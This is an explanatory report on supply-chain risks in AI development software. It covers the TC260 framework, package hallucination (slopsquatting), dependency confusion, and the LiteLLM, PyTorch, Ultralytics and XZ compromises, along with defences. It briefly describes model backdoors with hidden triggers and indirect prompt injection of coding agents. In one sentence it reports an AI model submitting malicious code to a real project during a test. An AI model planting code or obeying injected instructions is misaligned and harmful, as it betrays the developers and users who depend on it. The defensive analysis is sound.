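# Backdoors and logical flaws in AI development toolkits, feature libraries and APIs

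## What AI software is built from and how it can be compromised

An AI system consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it: libraries that prepare the model's input, a program that runs it, and connections to other companies' services. Teams usually download most of the code, and often the model, from public sites where strangers publish their work. A system's software supply chain is all the code, files, services and people it depends on. Mistakes and deliberately planted code anywhere in that chain can end up in the team's product.

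In 2021, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that machine learning had spread so fast largely because people shared tools, datasets and finished systems. It said that trust in these shared resources was also a weakness, because anyone who tampered with one could reach everyone who used it.

### A small chatbot and its parts

Suppose a small team at an online shop builds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders. When a customer types a question, a framework, here a Python library that does the routine work of such applications, looks up the order and combines it with the question into one text. The framework sends this text to a model server, a program that keeps a model loaded in memory and answers requests over the network. The server first runs the tokenizer, which splits the text into short pieces (tokens) and replaces each with a number,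 because a language model computes only with numbers. It then runs the model, a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Finally, the tokenizer converts the model's output into a readable answer.

When a question is too hard for the downloaded model, the framework sends the text through a hosted API to a larger model at another company. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. A hosted API runs on the provider's computers, and the team identifies itself with a secret key.

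| Part | Typical example | Who maintains it | How the team gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangChain | A company of the same name, with outside contributors | Download from PyPI |
| Model | Qwen | Alibaba, though other people publish altered copies | Download from Hugging Face |
| Tokenizer | Qwen's vocabulary file and the code that reads it | Alibaba for the file, Hugging Face for the code | With the model, and from PyPI |
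| Model server | vLLM | An open-source project that began at the University of California, Berkeley | Download from PyPI |
| Hosted API | OpenAI's or Anthropic's | The provider | Over the network, with a key |

PyPI is Python's package registry, a public store from which installers fetch code libraries. Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a public site for sharing trained models. Almost anyone can open an account and publish on either, and nobody reads each upload before it goes public.

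The table leaves out most of the code. The framework needs other packages, called dependencies, to run. Those packages have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. A team that asks for one package may receive dozens, some of them written by a single volunteer in their spare time, and all of them run with the same permissions as the package the team chose.

A team that uses a hosted API has no model file to inspect. It can examine only the requests it sends and the responses it receives, and the provider can change the model without changing the API's address.

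### Hashes, signatures and CVEs

Defenders can identify an exact file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single byte produces a different hash. If the shop's team records the model file's hash on the day it tests the model, and the server computes the same hash a month later, the server has the file that the team tested, but the match doesn't show whether that file was harmless.

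A publisher signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the signer was the publisher or that the file is safe, because a thief with a stolen key can sign malware, and an honest publisher can sign a file without knowing everything in it.

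A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, made up of a year and a number. Scanning tools compare the versions a team has installed with published lists of CVEs. Versions that pass the scan may still have flaws that nobody has listed yet.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish four terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. They define a vulnerability, somewhat more broadly than usual, as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. A threat is the harmful event that the weakness makes possible, an attack is a deliberate act by an adversary, and risk combines likelihood, exposure and impact. If the shop's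 model server accepts requests without a password, that weakness is the vulnerability, and a stranger reading customers' orders is the threat. The risk is far smaller if only computers inside the office can reach the server, although the vulnerability is the same.

### Mistakes, wrong rules and planted code

An accidental vulnerability is a security flaw that nobody intended. For example, a developer might write a model server that lets users upload files without checking the file names, so an attacker can name a file so that it overwrites one of the server's settings files.

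A logical flaw is code that runs without error but follows a wrong rule. It can produce a wrong result, for example if the chatbot's code cuts off the end of long messages, where customers usually put the question. It can also grant access it shouldn't. If the framework checks the customer number in the login but fetches the order for the customer number in the request, it can show one customer another's address.

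A planted backdoor is code that someone added deliberately. Attackers got such code into releases of LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single interface to many hosted models.

These categories overlap. The mix-up of customer numbers is both a logical flaw and a vulnerability, and it may well receive a CVE if it occurs in a public framework. The badly shortened messages will probably never receive one, because nobody has gained access to anything. The chatbot only gives poor answers, and no error message prompts anyone to investigate. Intent is even harder to establish. A missing check looks the same in the code whether the programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose, and a careful attacker will prefer a backdoor that looks like a mistake.

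The distinction between accidental vulnerabilities, logical flaws and planted backdoors matters most for the repair. For an accidental vulnerability, a team installs the corrected version and looks for signs that anyone exploited it. For a logical flaw, the team also has to find the wrong results that the code has already produced. If the team has run a planted backdoor, it has to assume that the backdoor's author had access to the machine, replace every password and key on it, and usually rebuild it.

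### Two meanings of "backdoor"

Security engineers and machine-learning researchers use the word "backdoor" for different things. A software backdoor is code planted to give its author access to the machine running it. For example, an altered model server might connect to the attacker's computer every hour and run any commands it receives. A model backdoor is behaviour planted in a model and activated by a chosen trigger in its input. The shop's chatbot might answer normally until a message contains an odd phrase, then send the customer a link to a fake payment page.

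A software backdoor consists of instructions that a person or a scanner can in principle find and read, whereas a model backdoor is spread across weights that look like any others. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, call the triggers for model backdoors nearly invisible to code review and to lists of a system's components. They write for Trend Micro, which sells security products, but this point holds regardless of who makes it. Reviewers have no line of code to inspect, and a component list records which model a team uses but not how it behaves.

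Software backdoors and model backdoors are easy to confuse because a model file can carry either. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, let a file run code when a program loads it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses "malicious AI models" for models that execute unauthorised code once inside a system, for instance to copy out data or open up access. In this report's terms, that is a software backdoor delivered in a model file. Moving the weights to a format that cannot hold code removes the software backdoor but leaves a model backdoor intact, because a model backdoor is in the weights themselves.

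Software and model backdoors also differ in what they can damage. A software backdoor exposes everything the machine can access, including files and keys unrelated to the chatbot. A model backdoor acts only through the model's output, so in a chatbot that only displays text, it produces bad answers. But Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that applications increasingly let models read email, change databases and run commands, which turns a bad output into an action. If the shop later allows its chatbot to issue refunds, a hidden trigger could cost it money without anyone breaking into the server.

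### The TC260 definition and its revisions

The practice of treating flaws and backdoors in APIs, feature libraries and toolkits as one risk comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. Under the heading "Risks of exploitation through defects and backdoors", the committee warns of logical flaws and vulnerabilities in the standardised APIs, feature libraries and toolkits that developers use to design, train and verify models, as well as in development interfaces and the platforms that models run on. It adds that someone may deliberately embed backdoors in any of these.

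The clause does not define "feature library". In machine learning, a feature is a value that a model takes as input, and a feature library is code that turns raw data into features. For example, it might turn a date of birth into an age, or a photograph into a grid of brightness levels. The tokenizer does this job in the shop's chatbot. Mistakes in such code can go unnoticed for a long time because a model will accept any numbers of the right shape and return an answer.

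TC260 lists backdoors in the model itself separately, under the risks of stealing and tampering with algorithms, and lists poisoned training data under data risks. Its clause on "supply chain security" concerns foreign export restrictions that could cut off chips, software and tools, a much narrower sense than the one used here. As a technical countermeasure, it advises developers to consider the supply-chain security of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, track vulnerabilities, and repair them promptly. This is sound advice for accidental vulnerabilities, which have CVEs to track, but it helps much less against a backdoor that nobody has reported.

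The committee has revised the document every September since. The 2025 version kept the overall structure, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The new version added a category for wider social and environmental effects, graded risks on five levels, and arranged its guidelines by stage of a system's life. Some of the new guidance applies directly to third-party software. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists vulnerability checks on third-party tools during deployment and mechanisms for returning to an earlier version during research and development.

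Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to another addition, a warning that defects in an open-source base model can spread to everything built on it. Version 1.0 already covered flaws passing from foundation models to the models derived from them, and the 2025 text applied the concern specifically to open-source models. It recommended that developers strengthen their assessment of how such flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, which seems fair because the recommendation doesn't specify a test that a team could run.

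The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its list of risks still begins with those inherent in AI technology, and it has a separate appendix on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. It also pays more attention to the security of open-source software and supply chains, according to an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In that interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is non-binding guidance, though regulators can judge companies against it.

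### Attackers and what they want from a developer's machine

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by their access, from users who can only type prompts to insiders who control logs, stored data and model versions. Their supply-chain attacker can alter model files, tokenizers, packages or plug-ins before these reach the victim. This classification helps a team choose defences, such as signed files and dependency scans against outside tampering, and divided duties and audit logs against insider abuse. An outsider who steals an employee's login gains an insider's access.

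Attackers' motives vary more than their methods. A thief wants something to sell or use, and will usually take whatever a broad attack brings in. A state has the resources to wait, and many security researchers suspected a government was behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before planting the backdoor, which the engineer Andres Freund discovered in March 2024. An insider may act from a grudge or for money, and doesn't need to break in.

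Careless maintainers belong on the list even though they attack nobody, because the outcome for users can be the same as in a deliberate attack. A maintainer who reuses a password or leaves a publishing key in a public file gives an attacker a way to release software under a trusted name.

TC260 warns in its 2026 preface that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. A developer's own coding agent can also do harm by accident if it installs a package with the wrong name. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page it reads, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call indirect prompt injection.

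For most of these attackers, a developer's machine is a better target than the finished chatbot. It often holds cloud credentials, which a thief can use to rent computers at the team's expense or read the team's stored data. It also holds keys to hosted models, which work from anywhere, so the thief can use or resell them while the team pays. The machine may have direct access to graphics processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which the attacker can use to mine cryptocurrency or run their own models. If the developer maintains a public package, the machine may also hold the key for publishing it, which lets the attacker target everyone who installs the next version. Developers also run strangers' code on these machines every time they install a package.

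## Installing packages without installing malware

When someone on the shop's team runs `pip install litellm`, Python's standard installer, pip, fetches the list of LiteLLM's releases from PyPI and picks the newest one that meets the team's requirements. It picks a version of every dependency the same way, then downloads the files and unpacks them into site-packages, a folder where Python looks for libraries. If a package contains malware, the developer still sees the usual progress bar and success message.

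### When a package's code first runs

Some packages run code during installation. PyPI hosts packages as source distributions and wheels. A source distribution contains the original source code, and pip may have to run its build script to install it, so any malware in that script runs too. A wheel is a prebuilt archive that pip only unpacks, and a team can set pip to accept only wheels. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, wheels protect a machine during installation but not from code that runs afterward.

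After installation, Python usually runs a package's code when a program loads it with an import statement. A package that no program imports normally does nothing.

An installed package can run code without being imported if it places a file whose name ends in `.pth` in site-packages. Python reads every such file each time it starts. The files are meant to add folders to the places where Python searches for libraries, but Warsaw (2026) explains in *PEP 829* that Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", including any other code on that line. This code runs whenever Python starts in that environment, even for a script that doesn't use the package.

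Warsaw's proposal replaces these lines with a `.start` file, which names a function inside the package for Python to call. Reviewers and scanners can find and read a named function more easily than a long line of packed code. Python 3.15 introduced the new format, but the old lines will keep working until version 3.18 in packages that have no matching `.start` file. A malicious package can use a `.start` file too. Python's Steering Council noted when it accepted *PEP 829* that the change narrows one route of attack without materially altering the wider threat. In the meantime, a team can list the `.pth` files in site-packages and read any that contain import lines. Some legitimate packages install such files, so finding one isn't proof of an attack.

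### Why an unpinned install accepts new code

A requirement such as "litellm" or "litellm 1.80 or later" is unpinned because many versions satisfy it. Pip takes the newest, so two installs an hour apart can bring in different code even if nobody on the team has changed anything. A requirement for exactly version 1.80.0 is pinned. Many installs run unattended because build servers often set up a fresh environment every time they test a change.

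An unpinned dependency also undermines code review, because reviewers cannot catch a malicious version of a package that has not been published yet. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by researchers at SafeDep, a security company. In their scenario, an author publishes a harmless script that depends on an unpinned package, and reviewers approve it. An attacker later publishes a malicious version of the package, and the script fetches it on the next run, even though the script itself has not changed.

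### Lookalike and invented names

The simplest way to get malware onto a developer's machine is to publish it under a name one typo away from that of a popular package. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, most malware there arrives as new packages that either have lookalike names or rely on attackers persuading people to install them.

Language models are another source of wrong package names. When developers ask a model for code, the answer often includes an install command, and sometimes the package in that command doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one and wait for developers to install it. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025), Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025.

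For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked the recommended packages against the public registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the same researchers' summary of the study, reports that about 45% of invented names came back every time the prompt was repeated. An attacker can find such a name with a few queries and expect other people's models to produce it later.

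In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the one open model did no worse than the rest. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package using one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including small open ones, invented about 25% of Python package names. With retrieved reference material, they invented 11.5%.

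These rates are easy to overstate, because a Python library's import name can differ from its package name. For example, `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct import statements as inventions, and fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Attackers have so far registered few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 such names (roughly 1%) within about six months, and that at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. Churilov had also accidentally published a list of the 104 shared names and saw no sign that this attracted registrations, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware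 before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists is not enough to show that it is safe. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can register an invented name, which then passes the check, and add convincing documentation and a code repository. It is safer to copy the package name from the documentation of the project one wants, and to be suspicious of a package that is only a few weeks old. If a coding agent installs packages by itself, nobody has the chance to check them first unless the team restricts the agent to an allowlist of permitted packages.

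### A public package in place of a private one

Pip can also install the wrong package when the name is correct. Many organisations keep packages on their own server and set pip to look both there and on PyPI. If an outsider publishes a package on PyPI under the same name as a private one, pip may install the outsider's package instead. Security engineers call this dependency confusion.

In December 2022, a malicious package reached users of PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. PyTorch distributed its nightly builds (daily test versions) from its own server, along with a dependency called torchtriton. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip gave that copy precedence, according to PyTorch's *compromised nightly dependency*. Anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received it. The malware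 ran only when other code imported the triton library, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then collected environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys, along with SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as internet address lookups.

The uploader later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). People whose SSH keys had been taken could not verify the deletion. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI under the new name to keep others from taking it. Any team with private packages can do the same, or set its installer to fetch them only from the private server.

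### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In the cases described so far, the victim received a package they had not meant to install, but LiteLLM's users got the package they asked for, from its usual place on PyPI.

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their release pipelines, the automated steps that build and publish new versions. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February 2026, when an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's pipeline and stole an access token, a secret string that lets a program act under someone's account. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some that the attackers could use remained valid. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used them to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that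 runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines. Projects that used those labels then ran the group's code, which searched the build machine's memory for secrets. The real scan ran afterwards and produced normal output.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository.

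In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the code for LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests on to hosted models, and ran only when a program imported that code. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the malware even if nobody used LiteLLM. Accounts differ on whether the file ran during installation or the next time Python started, which on a working developer's machine is usually within a few minutes.

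The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to hosted models. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. It also tried to install a backdoor that contacted the attackers about every 50 minutes for more programs to run. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it tried to spread to every machine in the group.

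An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the malware in LiteLLM by accident. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes how a code editor plug-in had pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The malware's startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed. This was a bug in the malware, and Trend Micro judges that without it, the malware might have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

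PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined the releases, blocking installation, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. Other sources give shorter times, including "about 40 minutes" in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. During the attack, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times.

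PyPI's figures can also be used to estimate how many installs were unpinned. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 226,000 to 302,000 in the 152 minutes of exposure. The 119,000 bad downloads were 39% to 53% of that total. An install pinned to an older version would not have fetched the new releases, so this is roughly the share that was unpinned. PyPI's own estimate is 40% to 50%. The calculation assumes average traffic that morning and counts downloads rather than machines, and one build server can account for many downloads.

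Later attacks followed the same pattern. On 22 April 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of Xinference, a program for running models on one's own servers, which stole credentials on import and left nothing on the disk. The code contained the line "hacked by teampcp", but Abai (2026), in *A Poisoned Xinference Package Targets AI Inference Servers*, reports that the group publicly denied responsibility. Eight days later, malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, also stole credentials on import. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, found that the attacker had again bypassed the project's pipeline. PyPI quarantined both versions within hours, and Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, reports that Microsoft saw the malware on only a small number of devices. LiteLLM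 had another malicious release in October 2026.

### Lock files

The main defences against these attacks are lock files, waiting periods and private mirrors. They work at different moments, and none covers every route.

| Route | Lock file with hashes | Three-day wait | Private mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike or invented name | No help on the first install | Helps only if someone reports the package within three days | Blocks it unless someone approves the package |
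| Public copy of a private package | Blocks it if the team locked the genuine file | Helps only if someone reports the copy within three days | Blocks it if pip looks nowhere else |
| Malware in a trusted package | Blocks it until the team updates | Would have blocked the LiteLLM releases | Blocks it unless the mirror copies new releases automatically |

A lock file lists every package in a system, including indirect dependencies, with its exact version and the hash of each file. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file, because it records only names and versions. Tools that produce lock files include pip-compile and uv, a faster alternative to pip.

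A lock file would have protected a team throughout the 152 minutes of the LiteLLM attack, provided nobody updated it during that time. The official LiteLLM container image, which packages the program with everything it needs, was similarly protected because its dependencies were pinned. But if a team creates its lock file while a malicious version is the newest, it locks in the malware, and every later hash check passes.

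Installing a published library also doesn't apply its developers' lock file. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions. Anyone who newly installed one of those packages that morning could have received the malware, even if its developers used a lock file. The shop's team therefore needs a lock file for its whole application and another for the tools around it, since FutureSearch's copy arrived through an editor plug-in and the LiteLLM compromise began with a scanner. For components that a pipeline fetches from a code repository, PyPI recommends pinning to the hash of an exact change to the code, because the owner of a version label, or a thief with the owner's token, can point the label at different code.

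### Waiting before accepting a new version

Every team has to update its lock file eventually. A cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, so that others have time to find malware first. PyPI gives three days as an example. uv and recent versions of pip support cooldowns, and PyPI suggests setting one for the whole machine so that it also covers installs outside the main project.

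A three-day wait would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases with almost 70 hours to spare. It would also have blocked the malicious version of the telnyx package from the same campaign, which was available for 3 hours 42 minutes, and the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, which were also available for only hours. A team with a three-day wait could still have installed the fake torchtriton, which was available for about five days, but a seven-day wait would have blocked it.

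Seven days is also the most common choice among adopters. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates. In the ten months after Dependabot introduced cooldowns, 135 of these projects adopted one. Among configurations with a general delay, 64% set it to seven days.

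Waiting also delays security fixes, which leaves a known vulnerability open while attackers can read about it. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, therefore skip the wait for security updates, and a developer can override it by hand in pip or uv. The exception works only if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix, so PyPI advises teams to combine a cooldown with vulnerability scanning. A fix that a maintainer releases without an announcement still has to wait. For many teams the wait adds little delay, because developers are often slow to update even after a security warning, as Tanaka and colleagues note from earlier research.

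The objection that a cooldown relies on other people to detect the malware is harder to answer. If everyone had waited three days, nobody would have been using LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the first morning, and no crash would have exposed it. Some detection doesn't depend on users. Security researchers scan new uploads to PyPI, and reports from trusted reporters automatically triggered the quarantine of telnyx. But finding the LiteLLM malware depended on a user and on a mistake by the attackers. The backdoor in XZ Utils was public for about five weeks before Andres Freund noticed it, far longer than the usual cooldown. A cooldown is therefore likely to work for popular packages, which many people inspect, but unlikely to help with an obscure package that may be on PyPI for months before anybody opens it.

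### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a server inside an organisation that holds copies of packages, and developers install from it instead of from PyPI. If a person has to approve each new package, trying to install one whose name a model invented produces an error, and a public package cannot displace a private one as long as the installer checks only the mirror. Approving packages takes work, and developers who wait too long for approval may bypass the mirror.

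Many mirrors copy public releases automatically, which removes most of this protection. During the Trivy attack, malicious container images spread from Docker Hub, a public store for such images, to third-party mirrors, according to Trend Micro. Spracklen and colleagues note that a company's internal repository is only as good as its malware detection. A mirror, or the cache of past downloads on a developer's machine, can also keep a malicious file after PyPI has removed it. After the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch advised users to empty their caches as well as remove the package, because the next install could otherwise have restored the malware from the cache.

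## Checking who built a release

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload malicious LiteLLM releases, bypassing the project's release pipeline. Users could in principle have noticed, because a pipeline can attach evidence of origin that someone with only a stolen token cannot produce. LiteLLM added such evidence after the attack. In October, attackers published another malicious version, this time through the official pipeline.

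### Signatures

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a file since someone with the private key signed it, but the user still has to know which public key to expect. If an attacker can replace both the file and the key on a download page, the attacker's file will pass the check. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* recommends fetching the key from a fixed commit (a recorded change to the code, identified by a hash) so that nobody can swap the key later.

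Attackers can also steal a stored private key. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to store one. The pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the release with a temporary key and deletes the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The user then checks which pipeline signed the file, rather than which key.

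This works only if the user names the pipeline exactly. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so a valid signature proves almost nothing unless the user specifies who must have signed. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to require a specific workflow (a file of pipeline instructions) on a specific branch of the code, and warns against looser patterns.

Someone also has to check the signature. On Kubernetes, a team can install a controller that stops any LiteLLM container image from starting unless it has the expected signature. Amazon's cloud does not check these signatures when it starts an image, so teams using it have to add the check to their own deployment pipelines.

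### Trusted publishing

Projects have traditionally uploaded releases to PyPI with a token that works until someone revokes it. If the token is stored in the pipeline's settings, other programs in the pipeline may be able to read it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name stored credentials as one of three causes of the March attack, along with an unpinned scanner and a build environment that all steps shared.

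Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, replaces the stored token. A maintainer first registers with PyPI the repository and workflow that may publish the package. When that workflow runs on GitHub, a code-hosting site, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI, which checks that the repository and workflow match the registered ones. PyPI then returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it.

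PyPI can therefore verify that the upload came from the registered workflow, but not whether the person who started the workflow was authorized to do so or whether someone had altered it beforehand. PyPI also keeps accepting a project's older tokens until a maintainer deletes them. LiteLLM and telnyx switched to trusted publishing after the March attacks, according to PyPI.

### Build attestations

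An attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from which source a release was built. It typically contains the file's hash, the repository address, the commit and the workflow name. In stronger versions, the service that runs the build fills in these details, so a maintainer cannot easily falsify them.

A team uses an attestation by comparing it with what the team expects. If the shop's team knows that a package comes from a certain repository, it can reject a release from any other. PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024 and displays them beside the files. Pip did not check attestations when PyPI introduced them, so teams that wanted this protection had to add the check themselves.

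An attestation covers only the inputs that the build service recorded. Some projects keep their release instructions in one repository and fetch the product's code from another. An attestation can then correctly identify the first repository but omit the second, which holds the code that users run. LiteLLM's pipeline had this layout in October.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file. An outsider can then rebuild a release and compare its hash with the published one. If the hashes match, the published file came from that source, and nobody added code on the build machine. The exception is a compromised compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), which could add the same backdoor to both copies.

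Unlike the other three checks, a rebuild does not rely on the publisher's accounts or machines, but it takes much more work. Build tools often write dates, folder names and other local details into their output, and the developers have to remove every such difference. AI libraries are especially hard to rebuild because many contain compiled code for several kinds of processor. An outsider also needs time and computing power to rebuild each release.

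The table shows how the checks perform against six attacks, assuming that somebody runs them.

| Attack | Signature | Trusted publishing | Build attestation | Reproducible build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief uploads a release with a stolen publishing token | Catches it unless the thief can also sign | Prevents it if the project has deleted its old tokens | Catches it | Catches it |
| Someone alters a file on a mirror | Catches it | No help | Catches it | Catches it |
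| Stranger publishes a lookalike package | Only if the team knows the right signer | No help | Only if the team knows the right repository | No help |
| Attacker tampers with the build machine | No help | No help | No help | Catches it |
| Attacker points the pipeline at different source code | No help | No help | Only if it records the source that the pipeline fetched | Catches it if the outsider builds from the official source |
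| Attacker gets malicious code into the official source | No help | No help | No help | No help |

Checks on who built a release can't catch malicious code in the official source, because they all take that source as their starting point. Finding it requires someone to read the code or a tool to analyse it. Such code can come from AI models as well as people. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that an AI model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test that July.

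Jia Tan hid most of the XZ Utils backdoor in the public repository, disguised as test data, but put the instructions that activated it only in the release archive. Anyone who compared the two would have found this difference, along with harmless ones, because XZ's legitimate archives also contained generated files that were not in the repository.

### Earlier attacks on pipelines

In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed that outsiders could take over machines that PyTorch used for builds and tests. PyTorch ran some of this work on its own computers, which stayed on from one job to the next. GitHub's default settings required approval to run code from first-time contributors, but not from anyone whose earlier change the project had accepted. The researchers got a trivial correction accepted, ran their own code on one of the machines and collected credentials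 that would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases. They harmed no users, reported the problem to Meta, where PyTorch began, and described it publicly in January 2024.

Criminals used a similar weakness in December 2024 against Ultralytics, a company whose software detects objects in images. They got their own code into the project's build process through a flaw in its GitHub workflows, and the pipeline published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The miner wasn't in the public source code. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing, but this didn't stop the attack because the upload came from the registered workflow. The attestations later helped investigators trace the releases to the pipeline rather than to a stolen password.

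A few days later, the attackers used an old, unrevoked PyPI token to upload two more malicious versions. PyPI accepts attestations only with uploads made through trusted publishing, so a user who required an attestation would have rejected these two versions but accepted the first two.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its release process into a separate repository, adopted trusted publishing and signed its container images. Dholakia and Jaff expected signing to protect users even if someone stole publishing credentials or altered files in a registry. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the project's own account of the October attack, which involved neither stolen publishing credentials nor altered registry files.

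On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal system that ran coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't protect a key, because someone may already have copied it. Revoking the master key would have ended this line of attack, and the team had more than four months to do so.

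On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there, which the agents needed to propose code changes. LiteLLM had supplied a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, so the attacker gained full control of every repository. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this, because GitHub treats such a token as proof that the owner has already passed it. A token from a separate account with access to a few repositories would have been enough for the agents, and a thief could have done little with it except propose more changes.

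The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories that copied out any secrets the build system gave them, including tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. A project can restrict its secrets to workflows on an approved branch, which would have stopped an ordinary account, but an owner can lift that restriction. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to hosted models. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the attack, reports that three days after the attacker took the owner's token, someone registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's, to which the malware would later send stolen data.

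The release repository's approval requirement stopped the attacker at first. The attacker proposed a change that would make the repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository, but could not get the necessary approval, even with several engineers' tokens. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions and made the change directly. Jensen and Wang call this the noisier approach, because it leaves conspicuous entries in the audit log. An immediate alert to someone whose account was not compromised might have given the team time to stop the release.

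Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a LiteLLM release, and a special account that worked only from a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The new rule was meant to require two people, but GitHub could only check that two different accounts were used. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

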